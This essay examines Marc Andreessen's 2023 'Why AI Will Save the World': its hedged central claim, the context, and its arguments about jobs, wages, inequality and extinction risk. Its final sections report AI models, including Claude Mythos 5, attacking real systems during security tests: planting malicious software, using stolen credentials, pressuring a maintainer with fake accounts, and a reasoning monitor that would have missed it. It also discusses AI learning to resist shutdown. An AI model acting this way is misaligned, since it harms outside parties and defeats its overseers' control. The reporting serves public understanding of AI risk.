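# Marc Andreessen's claim that AI may be the most important and best thing civilization has created

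## What did Andreessen write, and what was he answering?

On 6 June 2023 the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay of nearly 7,000 words, on the website of his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He argued that artificial intelligence (AI) can improve everything people care about and that governments should let companies build it as fast as they can. He called most of the warnings about AI a moral panic, a spreading public fear out of proportion to the danger. Headline writers picked out his claim that AI may be the most important and best thing civilization has created.

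### The sentence and its hedges

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) calls AI "quite possibly the most important – and best – thing our civilization has ever created" and "certainly on par with electricity and microchips, and probably beyond those".

Andreessen is less confident about the larger parts of his claim. He is certain that AI matches electricity and microchips, and he thinks it probably exceeds them, but he calls it only a serious possibility that AI surpasses everything else civilization has made. "Most important" and "best" are also separate judgements. Hardly anyone calls nuclear weapons the best invention of the twentieth century, although they were among the most important.

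Shortening the sentence changes its meaning. The next day, Fortune magazine ran Shin's *3 reasons why VC billionaire Marc Andreessen thinks 'A.I. is quite possibly…'* (2023), with a headline that quoted the first half, including "quite possibly", but left out electricity and microchips. When the online newspaper The Free Press carried the essay as Andreessen's *AI Will Save the World*, the subheading called AI "quite possibly the best thing human beings have ever created" and dropped the claim about importance. Without "quite possibly", the sentence would rank AI above writing, farming and vaccines outright, which Andreessen did not do. The second half also matters because it contains the claim he was surest of and his only points of comparison.

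Later that month he put the claim more conditionally in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, published in Ben Thompson's technology newsletter, Stratechery. He told Thompson that AI could in effect make everybody smarter and that, if he is right about that, AI is the most important advance since "something like fire".

Others had already made comparisons on this scale. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, cited former Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) for the view that such tools might have as much impact as the printing press, electricity, or even the wheel or fire. Summers's comparison was about impact, whereas Andreessen also claimed that AI may be the best thing civilization has created.

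### Who Andreessen is

As a student at the University of Illinois in the early 1990s, Andreessen led the team that developed Mosaic. Wladawsky-Berger (2023) describes it as the first easy-to-use graphical web browser that programmers could adapt to a wide range of computers. Andreessen built on Mosaic when he co-founded Netscape, one of the defining businesses of the early web, and he later co-founded a16z.

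He is also an essayist. In "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011), he predicted that software companies would take over large parts of the economy, and many people in technology now regard the piece as prescient. In "It's Time to Build" (April 2020), he complained that Western institutions had failed to cope with the pandemic. He told Stratechery that New York City prompted the essay by asking the public to drop off rain ponchos at hospitals because medical staff had run out of protective gowns. He reused the title as a slogan in 2023, right after his policy plan for AI.

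In a profile of Andreessen later in 2023, TIME called the AI essay "a sequel post of sorts" to his 2011 essay. It also noted that he was heavily invested in AI through his firm, a16z, which had backed 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023.

### The spring of 2023

ChatGPT had been public for about six months when the essay appeared on 6 June, and OpenAI had released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March. Over the preceding ten weeks, public warnings, several from people who had built the technology, had moved discussion of AI's dangers from specialist circles into newspapers and legislatures.

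It began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not do so quickly. The letter is dated 22 March but seems to have reached the public a week later. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives 29 March as the day Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, and hundreds of others signed. By 5 May the Future of Life Institute had counted 27,565 signatures. The signatories wrote that humanity "can enjoy a flourishing future with AI" and wanted time to make the systems safe first.

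Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about smarter-than-human AI for two decades, wrote in TIME on 29 March that he had not signed the letter because it understated the danger and asked for too little. In that article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he called for shutting down all the large computer clusters on which companies train AI, and for a worldwide limit on the computing power anyone may use, with no exception for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement started building such a cluster, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line Andreessen later returned to.

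On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies current AI systems, announced that he had left Google so that he could speak about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away. He also worried about convincing fake images and text, and about AI's effect on jobs.

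Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May. *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate 'increasingly powerful' A.I. systems* (O'Brien, 2023) reported that he told the senators government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks". He proposed a new regulatory agency, and licensing and testing requirements that a company would have to meet before releasing a model (DW, *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*). At the same hearing, IBM's chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, asked for narrower rules that would cover particular uses of AI but not the technology itself.

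Then, on 30 May, one week before the essay, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it. Altman and the heads of two other leading laboratories, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, also signed, but no leader of Meta did.

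### Why he wrote it

Thompson asked Andreessen whom the essay was for, and raised the cynical reading that an investor was talking up his own holdings. Andreessen answered first that the technology industry has a duty to explain what it is doing. He then told Stratechery that people may hold whatever opinions they like, even hysterical ones, but that "the hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington, and it's arrived in Brussels". He felt he could no longer leave the demands for new laws unanswered. He compared the mood to witch burnings, the rise of Nazism and the public reaction to COVID.

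In May, O'Brien saw no immediate sign that Congress would write sweeping AI rules, though federal agencies had promised to use existing civil rights and consumer protection law against harmful products. European lawmakers were further along, with a draft law called the AI Act. Andreessen's account of the volume of the demands was better supported than his account of their prospects in the United States.

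### The essay from start to finish

Andreessen first defines AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control, and not the killer robot of films. He then argues that smarter people do better in almost every part of life, from health to conflict resolution, and that humanity used its intelligence to create science, medicine and art. He concludes that AI should improve all of these things because it augments intelligence.

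Andreessen then lists his promises, starting with an infinitely patient AI tutor for every child and an assistant for every adult that also serves as coach and therapist. Scientists, artists and leaders will each work with an AI partner. He also promises faster growth in productivity and wages, and new medicines. He says even war will kill fewer people, because commanders with AI advisers will make fewer terrible decisions. He ends the list by calling AI "humanizing", arguing that medical chatbots already show more empathy than human doctors.

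The famous sentence comes at the end of Andreessen's list of hoped-for benefits, before he has discussed any risks. In the next sentence he drops the hedges and writes that developing and spreading AI is "a moral obligation" that people owe to themselves, their children and their future. The famous sentence therefore connects the benefits to a duty to build AI, though a reader who knows only the quotation will take it for a forecast about a technology.

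Andreessen answers those who disagree by arguing that every important technology from electric lighting to the internet has set off a moral panic, and that AI has now set off another. He concedes that a panic can grow around a legitimate concern and that many new technologies have had bad results. He explains who gains from the alarm with an economists' model called Baptists and bootleggers, named after two groups from the American prohibition of alcohol. In the model, sincere reformers (the Baptists) and people who profit from a rule (the bootleggers) both push for it, and the profiteers usually get what they want. The bootleggers of AI, in his account, are chief executives who would earn more if regulation kept out new competitors. He names none of them, but Altman had asked the Senate for licensing three weeks earlier.

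The longest part of the essay takes up five risks in turn.

- **Will AI kill us all?** Andreessen calls the idea a category error. AI is mathematics and code, it has not evolved to fight for survival, and so it has no goals of its own and no wish to harm anyone. He adds that those who fear it offer no testable hypothesis, and he likens their movement to an apocalypse cult. He links here to a report on Hinton's departure from Google and to Yudkowsky's article, the source of the "airstrikes on datacenters" he mentions.
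- **Will AI ruin our society?** This is the worry about hate speech and misinformation. He replies that any system for restricting what AI may say will expand without limit, as he thinks it did on social media. He calls such restriction "AI alignment", a term that researchers use for something else: making an AI system pursue the goals its makers and users intend.
- **Will AI take all our jobs?** No, because the fear assumes a fixed amount of work to go round (economists call this the lump of labour fallacy). Machines raise productivity, prices fall, people spend what they save on other things, and the new demand creates new jobs.
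- **Will AI lead to crippling inequality?** No again. The owners of a technology make the most money by selling it to everybody, so they drive its price down until everybody can afford it.
- **Will AI help bad people do bad things?** Yes. He accepts this one without reservation, and answers that most such acts are already crimes and that the police, the military and other defenders can use AI as well.

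He sums up the first four risks as "not actually real". He then adds a danger of his own, that China "wins global AI dominance" and the West does not, and ranks it above all the others. He writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a way to control its population and intends to export that model. He answers with "We win, they lose", a slogan from Ronald Reagan's Cold War policy.

The plan at the end has five points. Big AI companies should be free to build as fast as they can, without obtaining rules that shield them from competition. Startups should be free to build just as fast. Open-source AI, whose code anyone may use and modify, should face no regulatory barriers. Governments should work with companies to use AI for defence against misuse, and the whole country should join in beating China. He ends by calling the engineers who build AI heroes, and says his firm is thrilled to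 fund as many of them as it can.

### The first weeks

Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'*, quoted the sentence for Fortune on the evening the essay came out, with all its hedges and both comparisons, and noted that AI is core to many of the startups Andreessen funds. The trade site SiliconANGLE, in *Actually, AI will save the world, not destroy it* (2023), described his picture of AI as "almost utopian". On 16 June, his own firm released a podcast, Andreessen and Casado's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), in which a fellow partner interviewed him. On 29 June, Fortune published Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (2023), a report on his Stratechery interview.

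Some early readers were persuaded. Steven Sidley, a professor at the University of Johannesburg, wrote in Daily Maverick's *We're not all going to die* that he had recently been drawn into AI pessimism and found the essay "refreshing and convincing". He thought it "sort of broke the internet", at least among people who argue about AI. He liked the rebuttal of the risks best, but found the passage on inequality a little weaker and wondered at first why Andreessen had singled out China rather than Russia, Iran or the largest corporations. Thompson told Andreessen in their interview that he mostly agreed with him, and warned readers that they might find his objections unsatisfying.

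Others were scornful. The newsletter Disconnect argued that a16z, which had been among the loudest promoters of cryptocurrency, was using the essay to promote AI instead because the crypto market had collapsed. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs annotated the essay with objections, mostly to how Andreessen argued. He noted that Andreessen calls AI infinitely compassionate when listing its benefits but merely code when someone asks whether it could be dangerous. Like Andreessen, Jacobs saw no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he complained that Andreessen had promised to judge that fear on its merits and had called people names instead.

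## Could AI be both the most important and the best invention?

Andreessen's claim combines two judgements that need different evidence. An invention's importance depends on how much it changes, for better or worse, so a technology that ended civilization would be the most important ever built. An invention can be the best only if the changes it brings are worth having.

An invented example makes the gap plain. Suppose a technology has a 95% chance of producing benefits worth +100 on some scale, and a 5% chance of producing a disaster worth −10,000. Its average value is

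0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−10,000) = 95 − 500 = −405.

This technology would matter enormously whether it went well or badly, and in nineteen cases out of twenty a historian could fairly call it a triumph. But anyone deciding by the average outcome would refuse to build it, because with these payoffs the bet breaks even only when the chance of disaster falls to just below 1%.

Andreessen's hedged claim holds in the example, because something with a 95% chance of going well is "quite possibly" the best thing ever made. But those odds alone do not establish his next claim, that people have a moral obligation to develop AI. That also depends on how bad the bad outcomes are and how likely each is, which he had not yet discussed. The numbers in the example are invented, and people who study AI disagree widely about the real odds.

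### The argument from intelligence

Andreessen argues that AI is good as well as important because intelligence improves nearly every outcome in life. Since AI augments intelligence, he reasons, it can improve nearly everything.

Andreessen cites decades of social science to support his claim about intelligence. These studies compare people within a society, and some of the advantages they find are relative. For example, he lists occupational status, but making everyone smarter would not create more top jobs. His argument works better for longevity, which he also lists, because one person's long life does not shorten another's.

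He also credits intelligence with raising living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Income cannot have risen that much. The worldwide average is roughly $20,000 a year, and nobody could have lived on $2 a year, a ten-thousandth of that. The figure makes sense only if it counts things such as antibiotics, which nobody could buy in the ancient world. Still, living standards have risen hugely, and intelligence had a lot to do with it.

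Jacobs objected that Andreessen lists what intelligence has achieved but leaves out the weapons it has produced. His best example is war. Andreessen hopes AI advisers will reduce deaths, but Jacobs replied that many commanders kill on purpose, so better advice would help them kill more. Andreessen's claim about intelligence could still hold on balance, even counting the weapons. But it does not follow that more intelligence will improve the world. More intelligence makes people better at getting what they want, and whether that improves the world depends on what they want and whom it hurts.

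The claim that AI augments intelligence is also imprecise. A child who learns algebra from a tutor becomes more capable, but a child who has a program do the homework may not. The research Andreessen relies on concerns people's own abilities, so it provides little evidence about people who let a machine think for them.

Jacobs's sharpest complaint is that Andreessen first presents AI as compassionate and then as mere code, which Jacobs calls a "bait-and-switch". Andreessen promises children "the machine version of infinite love", then writes that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will. Jacobs finds the same switch in how Andreessen treats values. Andreessen takes for granted what counts as helpful, but asks whose values should apply when somebody proposes to limit harm.

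Andreessen could reply that "compassionate" describes only how a program behaves, since a patient chatbot can comfort someone without feeling anything. But by the same reasoning, a program can do harm without feeling malice, so his remark about toasters is no longer reassuring.

Even if AI supplies useful intelligence, it does not follow that it will improve "nearly everything." In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied to intelligence the idea from economics that adding more of one ingredient helps only until something else runs short. Slow experiments, such as those that require waiting for cells to grow, limit what intelligence can achieve, as do missing data, laws, habits, and the limits of physics.

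Mathematics has few of these obstacles, and AI has made some of its most striking advances there. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is strong evidence that AI can do intellectual work of the highest order, but weaker evidence about what it can do in medicine, where a new drug still has to go through trials in patients.

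### As big as electricity?

Andreessen was most confident that AI is on par with electricity and microchips, which economists call general-purpose technologies. In the 1990s Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the term its usual meaning: a technology that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. The need for these further inventions explains why the benefits can take decades to arrive.

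The electrification of factories is the standard example. George (2026) reports in *The “AI Job Apocalypse” Is a Complete Fantasy* that only 5% of American factories ran their machines on electricity at the turn of the twentieth century, about 18 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. By 1930 electricity supplied almost 80% of manufacturing power. George is a partner at Andreessen's firm and has an interest in the comparison, but his account agrees with the economic historian Paul David's from 1990. Owners at first put an electric motor where the steam engine had stood and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The large gains came mostly in the 1920s, after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

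AI has spread much faster than electricity did. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, less than four years after it released ChatGPT. But that figure doesn't distinguish between a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe and a company that has rebuilt its accounts department around AI. The history of electricity suggests that rebuilding work around the technology matters more than casual use.

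National statistics do not yet show an effect on the scale of electricity's. American output per hour rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is close to the average since the Second World War. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gave a higher figure because it reported a single quarter's growth as an annual rate, which is a volatile measure.

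Ordinary productivity growth is consistent with both the optimist's view that AI is where electricity was in 1900 and the sceptic's view that it will never get much further. It does not support Andreessen's "certainly", which he wrote three years earlier with less evidence. Ranking AI above electricity and microchips is also awkward, because AI runs on both. Anyone who credits AI with everything it makes possible should also credit electricity and microchips with making AI possible.

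### Jobs and wages

AI could raise output enormously and still leave many people worse off if they could no longer earn a living. Andreessen thinks this fear rests on the lump of labour fallacy, and history supports him. By his account, after the outsourcing panic of the 2000s and the automation panic of the 2010s, the world had more jobs, at higher wages, than ever before.

He also says wages should rise because employers pay according to marginal productivity, which is what one more worker adds to output. If AI makes a worker more productive, her employer must pay her more or lose her to a rival who will.

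George writes that about a third of American workers farmed in the early twentieth century and about 2% did in 2017, yet the rest found other work. He also writes that spreadsheets eliminated about a million bookkeeping jobs in the country and created about 1.5 million for financial analysts. Travel agencies, his third example, employ half as many people as in 2000, but the pay of those who stayed rose from 87% to 99% of the average private-sector weekly wage. Jacobs, who disliked most of the essay, praised the passage on jobs for answering the question. He added that technology obviously does destroy particular jobs, and that the new ones may be less satisfying.

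The lump of labour fallacy is a mistake, but the more serious worry does not depend on it. Even if human wants are endless and new work keeps appearing, the extra demand will be for AI if it can do that work more cheaply than people can. Farmhands replaced by tractors could move into office work because tractors could not do it. *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts George's view with that of the economist Anton Korinek, who expects that if companies succeed in building AI as capable as people, "labor itself becomes optional for the economy".

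Andreessen considers a world in which machines replace all existing labour. He writes that prices would fall almost to zero, spending power would soar, and entrepreneurs would hire as many people and as much AI as they could, but he does not explain why they would hire the people. Most households also get their spending power from wages, so he is assuming part of what he needs to prove. Some prices, such as that of land in a crowded city, would not fall to zero however capable the machines became.

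### What comparative advantage promises

A text posted on Andreessen's social media account in March 2026 makes a better argument for why employers would still want people. It is unclear whether he wrote it. The argument rests on comparative advantage, a principle economists have taught since David Ricardo set it out in 1817. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still employs him, because every hour she spends typing costs her an hour of legal fees. He has a comparative advantage in typing because he gives up less to do it. Likewise, if AI is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns most and leave the rest to people.

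A hypothetical example shows the effect on wages. If an hour of AI costs $1 and provides 20 units of elderly care, each unit costs 5 cents. Employers will then pay a person who provides 2 units an hour no more than 10 cents an hour, because AI would do the same work for that amount.

If demand from other industries raises the price of AI to $1,000 an hour, a unit of care from AI costs $50, and the most she can earn rises to $100 an hour. She produces a tenth as much per hour as AI does, so her maximum wage is always a tenth of AI's hourly price. To earn $15 an hour, she needs AI to cost at least $150 an hour.

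Comparative advantage gives her work at either price, but she earns a living wage only if AI stays expensive. However, elderly people may prefer a human visitor and pay extra for one, and 10 cents would buy more if AI had also made food and housing very cheap. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei accepted the principle and expected it to protect workers for a while, but thought that AI would eventually become so capable and cheap that comparative advantage would no longer protect them.

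### Who gets the money?

Andreessen argues that owners of a technology get richest by selling it to everybody. His example is Tesla, which started with an expensive sports car and used the money to develop cheaper models. He concludes that customers capture most of the value, and links to a summary of research by the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their innovations create.

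This argument is persuasive about what people can buy, and free chatbots support it. But inequality also depends on what people earn and own. When AI gets cheaper, the care worker in the example benefits as a customer but also has to compete with it for work, so the falling prices that Andreessen counts on here push down the wage that comparative advantage was supposed to protect. People who own shares in AI companies, or the land under the data centres, do not face the same pressure on their income.

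### The American figures for 2026

Mass unemployment has not arrived. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000, but that unemployment fell to 4.0%. The lower rate is less encouraging than it seems, because it fell when thousands of people left the labour market.

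Office work looks weaker. In November the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. Its main finding, as Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs*, is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected from its growth between 2005 and 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Companies mostly held back on hiring rather than laying workers off.

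The researchers name AI as one possible cause, alongside higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree. It is hard to blame AI for the whole gap because the decline began five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies had reorganised anything around it. Andreessen favours the hiring spree as an explanation. Angelo (2026), in *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*, reports his view that AI is the "silver bullet excuse" for bosses who want to shrink overstaffed companies. Some white-collar figures have also improved. Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, found that openings in October rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both fields that seem exposed to AI. However, those openings had not necessarily been filled, and the hiring rate across the economy did not change.

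The evidence about young people implicates AI more directly, because researchers can compare people according to how much of their work AI can do. Lichtenberg cites Stanford researchers who found a 16% relative fall in employment since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that among new graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Lichtenberg also lists several studies that found little or no effect on overall employment. Both sets of findings can be true, since new graduates are a small part of the workforce.

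The evidence so far supports Andreessen's claim about wages less than his claim about jobs. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose 3% in a year while prices rose 3.7%, so the average hour of work bought less than before, although it produced about 2% more. One year proves little about a long-run tendency. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, examined AI's role by comparing 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people do with Claude. In the occupations with the most AI use, it found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 and no detectable change in employment. Edlich and Slok concluded that companies were keeping the gains from AI. But the losses fell on the lowest earners, whose pay had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, and some of the decline may have happened because that rapid growth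 ended.

Labour's share of income has also reached a record low. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to the Main Street Independent (2026) in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6%…*, and 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Andreessen said AI would not cause this, but the decline started long before AI could have caused it. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) uses a different official measure, on which the share fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Researchers have blamed weaker unions, the rise of China and technological change in general, according to *The American Economy Is Growing, But Workers Are Getting A Shrinking Slice* (Hyatt, 2026). AI may have sped up the latest part of the fall. To find out, economists would need to check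 whether the share fell furthest in the industries that use AI most, which the national total does not show.

### The same hopes with more fear

Amodei's hopes for AI are at least as large as Andreessen's. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he suggested that AI could pack 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and he hoped to see most diseases defeated and poor countries grow rapidly. He also wrote that most people underestimate both how bad the risks could be and how good the benefits could be.

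He turned to those risks in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worried about AI systems that act against the people who run them, terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons, and governments that use it to seize or keep power. He also thought the labour market might not adjust as it had before, because AI is improving so quickly across so many kinds of mental work that it may already be able to do the jobs displaced workers would move to.

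Amodei sells AI, so he gains when people believe it is powerful, and Andreessen would say he also gains from regulation. But Amodei's two essays show that a person can share Andreessen's view of the benefits and still take seriously the risks of mass unemployment and extinction, both of which Andreessen dismissed.

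## Does the essay's dismissal of extinction risk hold up?

Andreessen wrote that the danger of AI killing everyone is "not actually real", which is a much stronger claim than that nobody has proved it. Even a small chance of everyone dying matters, so he needs to show that the chance is negligible. His critics can refute his arguments without showing that AI will kill anyone.

### Goals without life

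Andreessen's main argument is that people who fear AI make a category error by attributing goals to it. In his view, only living things that evolved to compete can have goals.

A chess program shows why we can't assume a machine is harmless because it has no desires. The program works out what could follow from each move, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best score. If its opponent blocks one attack, it finds another. Nobody thinks the program enjoys winning, but it will still take an opponent's queen when that move scores best.

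Programs can also acquire aims that nobody wrote into them. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself. Its training rewarded only the result of each game, yet it learned to hold on to valuable pieces because that helps to win. Researchers worry about a similar effect in more general systems. An AI with almost any long task will do better if nobody switches it off, so training might teach it to resist shutdown without anyone intending that. Training may produce goal-seeking behaviour, as evolution does.

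Harm does not require intent, either. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen and shares much of his optimism, replied in June 2023 that the people who built the Chernobyl power station did not want a meltdown, and the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not want to release a pandemic. People still dispute whether that laboratory released one, but an accidental leak would be as deadly as a deliberate one. Neither example comes close to extinction, but Patel expected AI to be more dangerous because it could become more powerful than any human, and a reactor cannot try to prevent people from shutting it down.

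Christoph Janz, a venture capitalist who invests in AI startups, agreed with everything Andreessen wrote about the benefits. But in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, published on the blog of his firm, Point Nine, he objected to the claim that AI has no goals because it is not alive, which he thought was a strong contender for a prize for packing the most questionable assumptions into the fewest words. He answered with a well-known thought experiment in which somebody tells a very powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips without bearing anyone malice.

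Later that month Andreessen debated AI with Sam Harris, a writer trained in neuroscience, on Harris's podcast, *Making Sense*. In a 2016 talk, Harris had argued that a machine far more capable than people might treat them as carelessly as they treat ants. People do not hate ants, he said, and may even take care not to step on them, but they will destroy a colony that is in the way of a building. The comparison addresses Andreessen's point about malice, but it assumes that the machine has goals of its own, which Andreessen denies.

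In the passage on censorship in his essay for a16z, Andreessen writes that AI is "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world". If he is right, a badly specified task or a malfunction in that layer could do enormous damage even if the AI has no desires.

Read more generously, his argument is about evidence. A chess program pursues checkmate but has no goals outside the game. The language models of 2023 were statistical models that predicted text, and no evidence at the time showed that they were on course to develop aims independent of their users. That was a good reason to doubt anyone certain of catastrophe. But no evidence ruled it out either, and programmers were already trying to turn the models into agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Andreessen needed a reason to think that this attempt would fail or end harmlessly, and he doesn't provide one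 by pointing out that AI is not alive and did not evolve.

### False alarms and true ones

To support his charge of moral panic, Andreessen recommends Pessimists Archive, a project that collects old newspaper stories about the supposed dangers of inventions. He adds that the present panic is not the first about AI.

History justifies some scepticism, even towards experts who are worried about their own work. In 1974 leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The next year they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California. The feared epidemics never came, and governments later relaxed the rules. Hinton and Bengio could likewise be overestimating the danger of AI.

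But a collection of failed warnings leaves out the warnings that proved right. Two of those concerned the work of the American chemist Thomas Midgley. In 1921 he found that adding lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking. By 1925 public health researchers were warning that the exhaust would slowly poison people, but companies kept selling leaded petrol, and it was still sold for cars somewhere in the world until 2021. Midgley also helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which replaced poisonous gases in refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which manufacturers disputed for years. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production.

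Suppose that 95 of 100 alarms about new technologies were groundless. Someone who read only about those 95 would conclude that such alarms are always groundless, when the full record would imply a 5% chance that the next one is right. That is a high chance if the alarm is about extinction. No human record could include a case of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it down, so the absence of such cases can't show whether past dangers were tiny or people were lucky.

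Past panics are a reason to check new warnings for exaggeration, but readers still have to look at the danger itself.

### What could count as a test?

Andreessen calls the fear of extinction unscientific because nobody has said what would refute it. He asks what "the testable hypothesis" is and how anyone would know they were "getting into a danger zone."

This is Andreessen's best challenge, because a person who predicts that AI will kill everyone someday can explain away any number of safe years. But his own assurance that it won't has a similar defect, since only the catastrophe itself could finally refute it. Engineers deal with this problem by testing parts of a prediction. For example, they can test a reactor's valves without causing a meltdown. Similarly, AI researchers can test whether models pursue a task by means their makers would forbid, and whether models stop when there are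 signs that real people will suffer.

Some of the evidence from 2026 came by accident. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

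In the most serious incident, a model called Claude Mythos 5 placed harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote that its surroundings were a simulation. Anthropic's researchers replayed the episode from various points, changing the evidence about whether the setting was real. Given stronger evidence that it was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

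A different model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the systems were real, although in most replays it carried on. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it later concluded that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly in pursuit of their tasks. It also regretted relying so heavily on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

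The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July, with internet access deliberately switched on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* counted 10 of 122 runs, across several models, in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the figure for Mythos 5 alone at nine of 43. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

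The institute then recreated the episode in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models.

Researchers can also test for this behaviour before a model's release, and newer models have done both worse and better than older ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that, in a fully simulated test, OpenAI's new model attempted such attacks more often than two of its predecessors. In Anthropic's replica of the September case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%, though the artificial setting may have affected how all of them behaved.

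These findings do not show that any model wants to kill or that AI poses a risk of extinction. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the assigned task, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Andreessen could fairly reply that people had told these programs to attack something, with safeguards off, and that the programs did so too zealously. But Patel and Janz were worried about exactly that kind of zeal, which also makes his description of AI as "controlled by people" look too confident.

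Andreessen's question about how we would know we were entering a danger zone still has no good answer. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not detected misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to classify the setting as simulated. A company has less reason to feel safe if it cannot tell when its models are becoming dangerous, whereas Andreessen treats the lack of a clear warning sign as a weakness in the case for worry.

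### Boasting, salaries and cults

Andreessen calls the fear unscientific, then questions the motives of the people who hold it. He suggests that some of AI's inventors warn about their work because doing so makes them look important. He quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." He says professional AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers", and he thinks the others who hold the fear belong to an apocalypse cult.

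Motives matter when someone asks to be believed on trust, but they cannot make an argument wrong. Fire inspectors earn their living from the danger of fire, and that danger is real. Judging arguments by motive would also discredit Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI. Janz has the same kind of financial interest and reached the opposite conclusion about the risk, while Hinton gave up a job at Google to speak freely. Janz complained that Andreessen was psychoanalysing people instead of answering them, and wrote that he would love to hear a convincing counterargument.

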